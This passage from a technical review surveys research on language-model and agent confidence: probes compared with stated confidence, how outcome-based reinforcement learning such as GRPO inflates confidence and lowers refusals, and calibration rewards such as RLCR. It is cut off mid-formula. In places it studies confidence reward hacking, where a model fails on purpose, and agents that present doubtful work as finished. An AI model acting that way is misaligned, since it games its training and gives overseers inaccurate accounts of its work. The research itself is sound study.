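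Ranking the methods by calibration alone would have given a very different order. For DeepSeek on Bash, token probability had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the four methods, 0.006, but its AUROC was no better than guessing.

Mammen and colleagues did not ask the agents how confident they were, so their results can't show whether the activations contain more information than the agents' stated confidence would have. The models are small, and ten turns is short for an agent. Each model attempted each task only once, so the probe could score well by recognizing hard tasks. They propose using the probe to step in before an action takes effect, but the version they tested averages over the whole run, and its accuracy partway through is unknown.

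### Probes and stated confidence on single questions

Studies of single answers have directly compared probes with stated confidence. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked models for their chance of success before and after solving a problem. Kale also trained probes on the hidden states at both points for five models with downloadable weights, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The table shows the best probe's score minus the stated confidence's score. The probe is better when the difference is negative for ECE or positive for AUROC.

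| Measure | Math questions | Logic questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, before solving | −0.01 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| ECE, after solving | −0.06 | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| AUROC, before solving | +0.05 | +0.09 | +0.11 |
| AUROC, after solving | +0.07 | +0.15 | +0.10 |

The improvement in ECE comes partly from an unfair advantage, because the probes learned from the outcomes of 60% of the questions. Recalibrating the stated confidence on the same outcomes might have closed much of the gap. Recalibration would not have changed AUROC, however, so the AUROC gains of 0.05 to 0.15 are better evidence that the activations contain information missing from the stated confidence.

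Solving the problem first also made some models' stated confidence more informative. On math, the average AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 0.59 to 0.62 for the five smaller models.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked in models' activations for the source of the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

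They then compared the directions of the two probes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so the direction that best predicted accuracy was nearly perpendicular to the one that best predicted stated confidence.

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems. Perpendicular probes can also give correlated estimates, because the numbers in a hidden state tend to vary together. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared ten directions for each property and found the two sets about as far apart as random sets. The probes evidently rely on mostly different features of the activations, but stated confidence can still be related to accuracy.

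The relationship also changed with the prompt. When Miao and Ungar computed the directions from the difference between high and low cases, the cosine similarity reached 0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence, but −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. They conclude that reasoning interferes with confidence, but the combined prompt asked for the rating first, and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

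They also changed stated confidence by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model runs. On math questions, this varied Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence between 18% and 86%. When they used the accuracy probe to set the strength of steering for each question, ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral-7B and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-7B. In effect, this procedure makes the model state the probe's estimate, so the lower ECE reflects the quality of the probe more than that of the model's own judgment.

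### Where stated confidence comes from

A model might produce a confidence rating from scratch when asked, or it might draw on an evaluation it made earlier. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these two possibilities, mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B, with trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. A model processes text from left to right, so its hidden state at the line break can't depend on the request that follows.

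Steering the hidden state at the line break changed the rating, while steering at the next token had no effect. The researchers also replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a different question. The rating fell if the model had been less confident about that other question and rose if it had been more confident.

In another test, they prevented the position that produces the rating from drawing directly on certain earlier text. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, the same as in a control condition, while blocking the line break after the answer changed up to 21%. The model therefore seems to evaluate its answer as soon as the answer ends, store the result and retrieve it when asked for a rating. The information probably reaches the rating in other ways too, since most ratings did not change.

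The stored evaluation contains more information than token probabilities do. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for six measures based on token probabilities. But stated confidence was slightly worse than the answer's average token probability at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

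In another paper, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether internal confidence affects what a model does. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with an option to decline. When the model's confidence in the first round was ten percentage points higher, it was about 12 points less likely to decline in the second.

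To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B. Without steering, it declined 28% of the questions. The strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Part of this effect was built into the method, because the researchers derived the steering direction from the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for the option to decline. Steering along that direction should change how often the model declines, even if the direction does not represent confidence in the answer.

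Internal confidence can also influence a decision without being accurate. Just before Gemma answered, its activations predicted the answer's correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, about the same as its token probabilities (0.62). An agent's decision to stop working might depend on a similar internal signal, but these experiments covered only multiple-choice questions.

### Hard tasks, long answers and visible clues

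A probe may predict success only because it recognizes hard tasks, long answers or hesitant wording. None of that requires access to activations.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested hidden-state probes on agents, using two models that had each attempted 500 tasks ten times. Early in a run, the probes and the study's other monitors were weak at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task, with a reported within-task AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55. The action probe's average of 0.76 could therefore be much lower within tasks, although that probe uses whole runs and later signals tend to be stronger.

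*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem with single answers. Its questions fall into categories that models answer correctly 62%, 33% and 20% of the time. Hidden states predicted correctness at most about three percentage points better than prompt features did. Within a category, this advantage was consistent with zero.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, had a 2.6-billion-parameter model answer each of 1,164 logic questions several times, then compared its answers to the same question. The model runs its layers four times for every token. A probe used only the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, from answers that had not stated a conclusion by then.

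Across questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.683. Token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question, such as its length and the number of steps needed, reached 0.681. Adding the probe to these gave 0.734, but the interval for the improvement just included zero.

The probe detected something besides question difficulty. Across 73 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, it scored the correct answer higher in 74% of them (interval 64% to 83%). The baseline did so in 52%, about the same as guessing.

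But much of this signal was also in the visible text. A small language model trained to predict correctness from the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, at 72%. Both seem to have relied on how soon an answer reached its conclusion. The incorrect answer got there sooner in most pairs, and the probe did well on those pairs but only about as well as guessing on the others. Kirin's probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on math word problems and 57% on a second version of the model, and neither result was clearly better than chance.

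*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with a classifier that saw only the text, using two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard math problems. The text classifier used eleven features, including how often the model checked its work or backtracked and where the final answer appeared. The probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both models, and the text classifier's was 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe was reliably better, but by less than the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for a meaningful advantage.

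They also checked which failures the probe missed. They restarted the model from many points in each failed attempt to see whether it could still reach the right answer. In some attempts, it could until one step, after which almost every continuation failed. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe still rated 81% of these attempts at least 50% likely to be correct, compared with 47% of the failed attempts that the model could have rescued right up to the end. This is a serious weakness for agents, because their failures on long tasks often begin with a single unnoticed mistake.

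A weak result from a linear probe is ambiguous, because the probe can miss information that a more flexible one would find. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe on GPT-OSS-20B had an AUROC of 0.64 when the model reasoned at length, while a small neural network trained on the same activations reached 0.76. When the probes instead predicted the model's exact success rate on each question, the neural network lost more accuracy under long reasoning than the linear probe did.

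### What a gap between probe and statement means

If a probe predicts success better than stated confidence does, the activations contain useful information that is missing from the statement. A probe can't show whether the model is able to use that information, so the result doesn't establish that the model knew it would fail but didn't admit it. In their study of how stated confidence forms, Kumaran and colleagues found that probes could predict correctness even from positions where changing the activations had no effect on the confidence rating.

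A probe can also detect an error without predicting its effect on the outcome. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) gave small models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced one of the earlier results with a wrong number. A probe trained to detect the replacement had an AUROC above 0.98 for all five model versions tested, but it was near chance at predicting whether the wrong number would lead to a wrong final answer. A probe trained on the final answers might have done better.

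A probe can also measure something different when the situation changes. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to recognize correct first answers from Qwen2.5-7B, then used it unchanged when a user asked the model to answer again. The probe's estimate rose on 79 of the 80 questions where the model gave another wrong answer. In this model, the probe seemed to track whether an answer persisted rather than whether it was true. There was some support for the same pattern in Llama-3-8B, but it did not hold on new questions in four other models. An agent that repeats its conclusion while checking its work could raise a probe's estimate in the same way, without finding any new evidence.

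A probe's accuracy may come partly from what it learned from its training labels rather than from what the model knows. Suppose researchers train a probe on thousands of runs in which an agent corrects sales reports. Runs in which the agent finds two conflicting spreadsheets usually fail, so the probe learns to give them a low estimate of success. The agent's activations would only have to encode that there are two spreadsheets. The probe would learn from the success labels, which the agent never saw, that such runs usually fail.

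## Comparisons of models before and after outcome-based reinforcement learning

Outcome-based reinforcement learning uses success labels as rewards, so successes and failures change the agent's parameters. The reward depends only on the result, so this training may not teach the agent to recognize its failures.

An agent that has a 60% chance of completing a task, and earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, earns 0.6 on average whether it states a confidence of 60% or 99%. If the reward also subtracted the Brier score, the agent would earn 0.39², or about 0.15, less on average by stating 99% than by stating 60%. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) conclude that calibration does not emerge from a correctness reward and needs its own training.

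The reward does affect whether a model answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns more on average than admitting ignorance. Similarly, an agent that presents doubtful work as finished earns at least as much as one that reports that it could not finish.

### How GRPO turns grades into updates

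Many of the experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this kind of training. It works in four steps:

1. The model attempts the same task several times.
2. A grader gives each attempt a reward *r*.
3. The algorithm computes each attempt's advantage, *A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. It makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go.

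If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, including any statement of confidence. Suppose the model states 90% in both successful attempts and two of the failed ones, and 50% in the other four failed ones. The advantages add up to +2.31 for the attempts that state 90% and −2.31 for those that state 50%. Training therefore makes "90%" more common, even though the model fails this task three times out of four.

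In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that if a model's confident attempts at a question succeed more often than its hesitant ones, the update that improves accuracy also raises average confidence. A model can therefore become more overconfident because it has some ability to tell its good attempts from its bad ones.

They also argue that a correctness reward drives a model to put all its probability on a single correct response to each question. The reward alone does not require this, because any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward. But training often does concentrate a model's outputs, according to research reviewed in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). This is harmless when the favored answer is right, but on an unfamiliar question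 the model may favor a wrong answer just as strongly. That would also raise any confidence estimate based on token probabilities or agreement between runs.

### How normalization can distort probabilities

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found a separate problem in GRPO's third step. They trained models to state the probability of an uncertain event, using the logarithmic score as the reward. That score is proper, so training should have produced calibrated probabilities.

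They began with 10,000 simulated yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each category with its own probability of "yes", and a minimal model that only had to choose a probability for each category. They then trained Qwen3-4B on results from real experiments to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a particular trait of a cell. They compared GRPO with a version that does not divide by the standard deviation and with two other algorithms, RLOO and PPO. RLOO compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the others in its group, and PPO compares it with a learned prediction of the reward.

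| Algorithm | ECE, simulation | AUROC, simulation | ECE, genes | AUROC, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

In the simulation, the model trained with standard GRPO ended up stating 99% for every category with a probability above one half and 1% for every category below it. This did not show in its accuracy, because all four models predicted the more likely outcome equally well.

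Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and the model makes a group of two attempts, stating 70% in one and 90% in the other. The 90% prediction scores 0.25 higher than the other if the event happens and 1.10 lower if it does not. Without the division, it scores about 0.15 lower on average, because 0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 1.10 is about −0.15. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes both differences the same size, so the better prediction always gets +1 and the worse one −1. The 90% prediction then gains 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, and training favors it.

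Larger groups preserve more information about how bad each error was, but Bereket and Leskovec still found the same bias in simulated groups of 1,000 once the predictions had begun to cluster. Their calculations also show the bias for rewards based on the Brier score, though they did not train a model with such a reward.

Bereket and Leskovec rewarded stated probabilities, and all the predictions in a group shared one outcome. When each attempt instead earns 1 or 0 for its own result, the division mainly changes how much weight each task gets in training. Their finding is therefore more relevant to developers who add a confidence score to the reward, although Ma et al. and Fan et al. both cite it to support the claim that correctness rewards make models overconfident.

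### The same model before and after training

Damani and colleagues measured how rewarding only correctness affects a model's stated confidence. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with a modified form of GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing one or both relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of them. They tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets, including trivia, math and science.

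| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | After training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Six other sets | Before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| | After training | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The scores after training match those of a model that always states 100% confidence. With an accuracy of 63%, such a model would have an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. Before training, average confidence was at most about 93% on both groups of questions. ECE improved on HotpotQA because accuracy rose by 23 points, even though confidence became less informative. On the other questions, where accuracy hardly changed, the higher confidence made ECE worse.

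The model gave only answers during training, and the researchers first asked for its confidence in the tests, so some of the change could come from a reduced ability to follow an unfamiliar instruction. Fan and colleagues found that stated confidence clustered on the same few values for right and wrong answers, both before training and after GRPO, so poor discrimination does not begin with this kind of training.

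Ma and colleagues tracked the confidence of Qwen3-8B, with extended reasoning turned off, as they trained it on math problems with GRPO. On the 2024 AIME, a math competition for high school students, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and accuracy also improved. Because higher accuracy can lower ECE by itself, they used positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This error rose from 0.312 to 0.362, so confidence seems to have risen about twice as much as accuracy.

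The test has only 30 problems, which the model attempted eight times each, so the exact size of the change is uncertain. The description of the experiment also does not specify whether the model stated its confidence or the researchers computed it from token probabilities. Token probabilities would probably rise as training concentrates a model's outputs, even if the model's stated confidence did not change.

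### Falling refusal rates

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested whether training makes models less willing to admit that they can't answer. They trained four small models with PPO on about 40,000 math problems and told the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. All the problems were answerable, so that reply never earned a reward.

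After training, the models rarely declined unanswerable questions, such as a word problem with a key number missing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of one set of unanswerable math problems before training and 8% afterwards. When the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for declining them, it declined 85%, while its accuracy on five sets of answerable problems fell by 0 to 7 points. The larger of the two base models and a Llama model improved about as much, but the smallest model still declined only 4%. For the larger models, at least, the low refusal rate was mostly due to what the reward encouraged, not an inability to spot missing information.

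Training without reinforcement learning can also reduce refusals. Tu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave no usable answer to 2,492 questions on a factual test. That number fell to 76 for a version trained only to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with outcome rewards, and to 63 for a version trained with reinforcement learning. All three were about 17% accurate on the questions they all answered. Imitating another model's output may therefore be enough to teach a model to always answer.

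### Agents that use tools

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in three setups: answering without tools, using a tool when prompted to, and using the tool after reinforcement learning. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for math. Each cell shows accuracy, followed by average stated confidence on the questions the model got wrong in all three setups.

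| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, by prompt | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5% / 0.879 | 34.3% / 0.901 | 43.1% / 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7% / 0.859 | 22.4% / 0.911 | 27.4% / 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2% / 0.968 | 4.4% / 0.915 | 18.2% / 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7% / 0.968 | 5.8% / 0.904 | 19.8% / 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4% / 0.971 | 48.6% / 0.913 | 77.0% / 0.890 |

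Models became more confident in their wrong answers when they used search and less confident when they used code. Training strengthened both effects. Xuan and colleagues attribute this pattern to the feedback from each tool. A search usually returns plausible text whether or not it contains the answer, while a faulty program may return an error.

This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the search and code agents worked on different kinds of questions and were trained with different methods. The confidence figures also cover only wrong answers. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose by 28 points and confidence in wrong answers by 7, so the overall gap between confidence and accuracy probably shrank. Still, the code results show that outcome-based training does not always raise confidence, which is consistent with a reward that does not constrain it.

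*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines when search agents decide to answer. It compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four search agents trained by reinforcement learning, using 28,493 runs in total. Another language model judged whether the evidence each agent had found was clear and sufficient. The paper's calibration error measures how far an agent departs from answering only when it has such evidence.

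| Agent | Answered without good evidence | Did not answer despite good evidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
| Untrained, with examples in the prompt | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 8.5% | 0.309 |

The trained agents were much less likely to answer without good evidence. Their overall calibration error barely changed, partly because they also more often declined to answer when the evidence was good.

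The same reward can explain both these results and the falling refusal rates, although the two seem to conflict. Searching again before answering can increase the reward because it may turn a failure into a success, but refusing to answer an answerable question never increases it.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared agents before and after GRPO training on multi-step tasks. They inserted a wrong action into runs by Qwen3-4B and let the trained and untrained versions continue from the same point. On FrozenLake, a puzzle in which the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes, the trained version succeeded 51.3% of the time and the untrained version 38.6%. On coding tasks, the rates were 38.5% and 22.9%.

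The agent did not generally choose better actions after training than it did before. In comparisons at ordinary points in a run, the trained version chose the better next action only 42.8% of the time on FrozenLake and 46.8% on the coding tasks. Its main advantage was in recovering from errors and in the later stages of a run. Better recovery might mean that the agent notices more of its mistakes, but an agent can also react well to a bad result without estimating its chance of success. The study compared the two versions' actions, not their confidence.

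In *Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), models predicted during training whether each of their attempts would succeed. With SDPO, the baseline training method, 77.7% of a model's predictions of success on tool-use tasks were wrong early in training, compared with 40.7% by the end. This improvement may come mostly from the model completing more tasks rather than from better judgment. Its best accuracy on separate test tasks was about 60%, so about 40% of its predictions would have been wrong even if it had predicted success every time. The tool-use tasks took a single turn. In a separate multi-turn task, the more common error was predicting failure for attempts that succeeded.

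In a training experiment on ALFWorld, the set of household tasks, Hathidara included a control that rewarded only the format of the agent's replies. The AUROC of the agent's stated confidence over the first few steps rose by just 0.019, with an interval from −0.010 to 0.051. Practice in stating confidence was evidently not enough to make it more informative. Because the control did not reward success at the tasks, it does not directly test outcome-based training.

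### Reasoning before stating confidence

Some evidence seems to contradict the claim that this kind of training harms calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, with ordinary versions of the same models. On six sets of questions, the reasoning models had better ECE, Brier scores and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. They were often better calibrated even when they were no more accurate.

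Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to what the models do while reasoning, such as trying another approach or correcting an earlier step. To test this, they had ordinary models imitate three examples of such reasoning, with no further training. The table shows the results on trivia questions.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71% → 71% | 0.135 → 0.091 | 0.714 → 0.784 |
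| GLM-4-32B | 78% → 80% | 0.150 → 0.029 | 0.631 → 0.796 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B | 73% → 71% | 0.118 → 0.096 | 0.712 → 0.798 |

Since the models' parameters didn't change, the improvement must come from the prompt and the reasoning it produced. In another test, the researchers removed the alternatives and corrections from a reasoning model's chains of thought, keeping only the steps that led to its answer. Accuracy stayed at 73%, but ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161 and AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.734.

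Qwen3-32B should offer another clean test because it can answer with or without extended reasoning, but its reported scores with extended reasoning may be wrong. The paper's main results list the same 16 scores for Qwen3 with extended reasoning and for a different model, QwQ, so one set is probably a copying error. Qwen3's reported ECE on trivia is 0.063 with extended reasoning and 0.207 without.

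Yoon and colleagues varied how much a model reasons before it answers, while Damani and colleagues varied whether it had received outcome-based training. Both effects can occur in the same model. While reasoning, a model can find evidence against its answer, such as a plausible alternative, and lower its confidence. But the training reward does not depend on whether the model reports that confidence accurately.

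Comparisons between released models mix the two effects, and ECE can be lower or higher after reinforcement learning. Tu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 had a lower ECE than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model (0.317 against 0.496), but DeepSeek-R1 was also more accurate. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, ECE was higher after reinforcement learning for reasoning (0.684 against 0.598). At least one of the "reasoning models" in the study by Yoon and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen, was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and had no reinforcement learning of its own.

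The same problem affects Barkan and colleagues' finding that reasoning models judged their success on long coding tasks no better than other models did. Reasoning may not help much on these tasks, or it may help while outcome-based training cancels the benefit. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test the same agent before and after that training, both with and without extended reasoning.

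## Training experiments that reward accurate confidence

A reward for correctness alone doesn't constrain the confidence a model states. One remedy is to make the reward depend on that confidence too, as Damani and colleagues did in reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, analyzes how uncertain the answer is and states a confidence. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between its stated confidence and that 1 or 0.

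Let *p* be the chance that the answer is correct and *c* the stated confidence. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − *c*)² and a wrong one earns −*c*², so the expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *c*)² − (1 − *p*)*c*² = *p*² − (*c* − *p*)².

The average reward is largest when the stated confidence *c* equals the probability *p* that the answer is correct, and it is then *p*². If the answer has a 60% chance of being correct, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.20. Because *p*² grows with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

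### How large the penalty can be

Without the correctness term, a model could score well by giving wrong answers on purpose. Under the Brier penalty alone, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 60% earns −0.24 on average, while a nonsense answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0, the highest possible reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, and observed it in training on ordinary question sets.

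They also worked out which rewards prevent deliberate failure. Suppose a model reports its true chance of success, *p*, as its confidence. If the Brier penalty has weight *k*, its average reward is *p* − *kp*(1 − *p*), which rises with *p* all the way from 0 to 1 only if *k* is at most 1. RLCR therefore uses a weight of 1. With a weight of 2, an attempt with a 40% chance of success would average −0.08, while a deliberate failure reported with zero confidence would receive 0. A penalty based on the logarithmic score is unsafe at any weight, because for very unlikely answers the expected penalty exceeds the expected correctness reward.

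Tan and colleagues connect the safe rewards to a quiz that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. Answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above *t*. Stating a confidence of *c* is like entering many such quizzes with different values of *t*, answering those with *t* below *c* and declining the rest. If each quiz has weight 2(1 − *t*), the weighted scores add up to 1 − (1 − *c*)² for a correct answer and −*c*² for a wrong one, which is RLCR's reward.

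### RLCR on questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR on their modified HotpotQA questions and, separately, on 15,000 math problems. They compared RLCR with two alternatives: rewarding correctness alone, and adding a second model of the same size trained to predict whether the first model's answers were correct.

| Trained on | Tested on | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
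|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | | With second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| | | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | | With second model | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| | | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Math | Math | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
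| | | With second model | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| | | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Math | Five other sets | Correctness only | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| | | With second model | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| | | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration on the questions it trained on, with almost no loss of accuracy. It also improved discrimination, which recalibration could not have done. The improvement is smaller than it looks from the ECE, because always stating 62% confidence on HotpotQA would have given a Brier score of 0.24, not much worse than RLCR's 0.21. On unfamiliar questions, RLCR did better than the second model, but its ECE was still above 0.20.

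Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from asking the model to analyze its uncertainty. On HotpotQA, the analysis lowered ECE from 0.37 to 0.34 for the model trained only on correctness and from 0.09 to 0.03 for the RLCR model. It also more than doubled the length of the RLCR model's output.

### Confidence at every step of a task

RLCR scores one confidence estimate per answer. But an agent needs estimates while it is still working, and a step often has no single correct action to score against. Hathidara therefore had an agent state, with every action, how confident it was that the whole attempt would succeed, and scored each estimate against the final outcome. GRPO already runs several attempts at each task, so getting these outcomes requires no extra runs.

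In live training, each step of an attempt with outcome *Y* gets

advantage = (*Y* − group mean of *Y*) + (*r* − group mean of *r*),

where *r* consists mainly of 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², with small additions for correct formatting and for the spread of the estimates. The formula rewards both success and accurate confidence. It leaves out the division by the standard deviation that Bereket and Leskovec found to distort stated probabilities.

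Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B offline, on recorded runs. The model read part of a run, chose the next action and stated its confidence, but the action had no effect on the run. The table shows pooled AUROC in three environments, including TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. The control predicts success using only the step number and the length of the model's output.

| Environment | Before training | After training | Control | After training, with the control's influence removed |
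|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

The control predicted success better than the trained confidence in two of the three environments. Training did add some information beyond position and length, because the figures in the last column were between 0.48 and 0.53 before training. But each game had only one recorded run, so the offline results can't distinguish easy games from good attempts.

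On ALFWorld, the untrained model's average uncertainty in choosing its tokens had an AUROC of 0.741, which was also better than that of the trained confidence.

The choice of scoring rule made little difference to AUROC on WebShop. Training with six different confidence rewards gave AUROCs between 0.820 and 0.882, with overlapping intervals, while training without a confidence reward gave 0.559. The six rewards may still differ in how well they calibrate probabilities, because one of them, the absolute difference, is not a proper scoring rule.

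### Live training and what it changed

Hathidara then trained the agent on its own live runs in ALFWorld, for 120 rounds of four tasks with six attempts each. Four versions of the reward reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. The success rate stayed at about 20%, so the agent did not improve its calibration by failing on purpose.

Much of the drop in ECE came from the agents learning that they usually fail. Their average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only about 5% of steps belonged to successful attempts. The trained agents' Brier scores, 0.044 to 0.054, were about what a constant forecast of the success rate would get. Over the first three steps, the agents scored 0.137 to 0.157, slightly better than the roughly 0.15 to 0.16 for a constant forecast.

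The reward itself encouraged part of the remaining overconfidence. One version added 0.4*c*(1 − *c*) to keep the stated confidence *c* away from 0% and 100%. With this term, an agent whose chance of success is *p* earns the highest expected reward by stating (*p* + 0.2)/1.4 instead of *p*. For a step with a 5.7% chance of success, that is 18%. The agent's average confidence in that version was 16%.

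The agent learned to recognize earlier which tasks it would fail. Before training, with randomness turned off, it stated 50% confidence at the first step of all 64 tasks in one test. After training, its first-step AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.70, compared with 0.56 for the untrained agent in the main evaluation. The agent makes this estimate before it gets any feedback on its actions, so it must rely mostly on the task.

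The model did not clearly learn which attempts at a task would fail. Over the first three steps, within-task AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards. Comparisons on the same tasks showed no clear change for any version. Each comparison used only 7 to 13 tasks, but the intervals include improvements of at most about 0.06.

The training procedure helps explain this. If all six attempts at a task fail, the success term is zero for each, and the confidence term favors the lowest estimates at every step. The agent can learn from these attempts that it usually fails at this kind of task, but it can compare successful attempts with failed ones only on tasks with mixed outcomes.

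In TextWorld, within-task AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.070 (interval 0.010 to 0.130) in a comparison on the same tasks, but the trained agent still averaged 0.506, about the same as guessing, and a control that rewarded only formatting reached 0.517. The live WebShop agents succeeded in fewer than 2% of attempts, too few to measure AUROC. For a 14-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, pooled AUROC rose by 0.032, with an interval that included zero. Hathidara trained each live ALFWorld version only once, so differences between the versions could be due to chance.

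### Search agents that lost accuracy

In other experiments, RLCR's reward made agents much less accurate. Xuan and colleagues trained three small models to answer questions with a search engine, using RLCR's reward, a version with one-third of its Brier penalty, and a reward of their own, the margin-separated calibration reward. Their reward is

- 1 + *β*₁(1 − (1 − *c*)²) for a correct answer,
- −*β*₂*c*² for a wrong answer,

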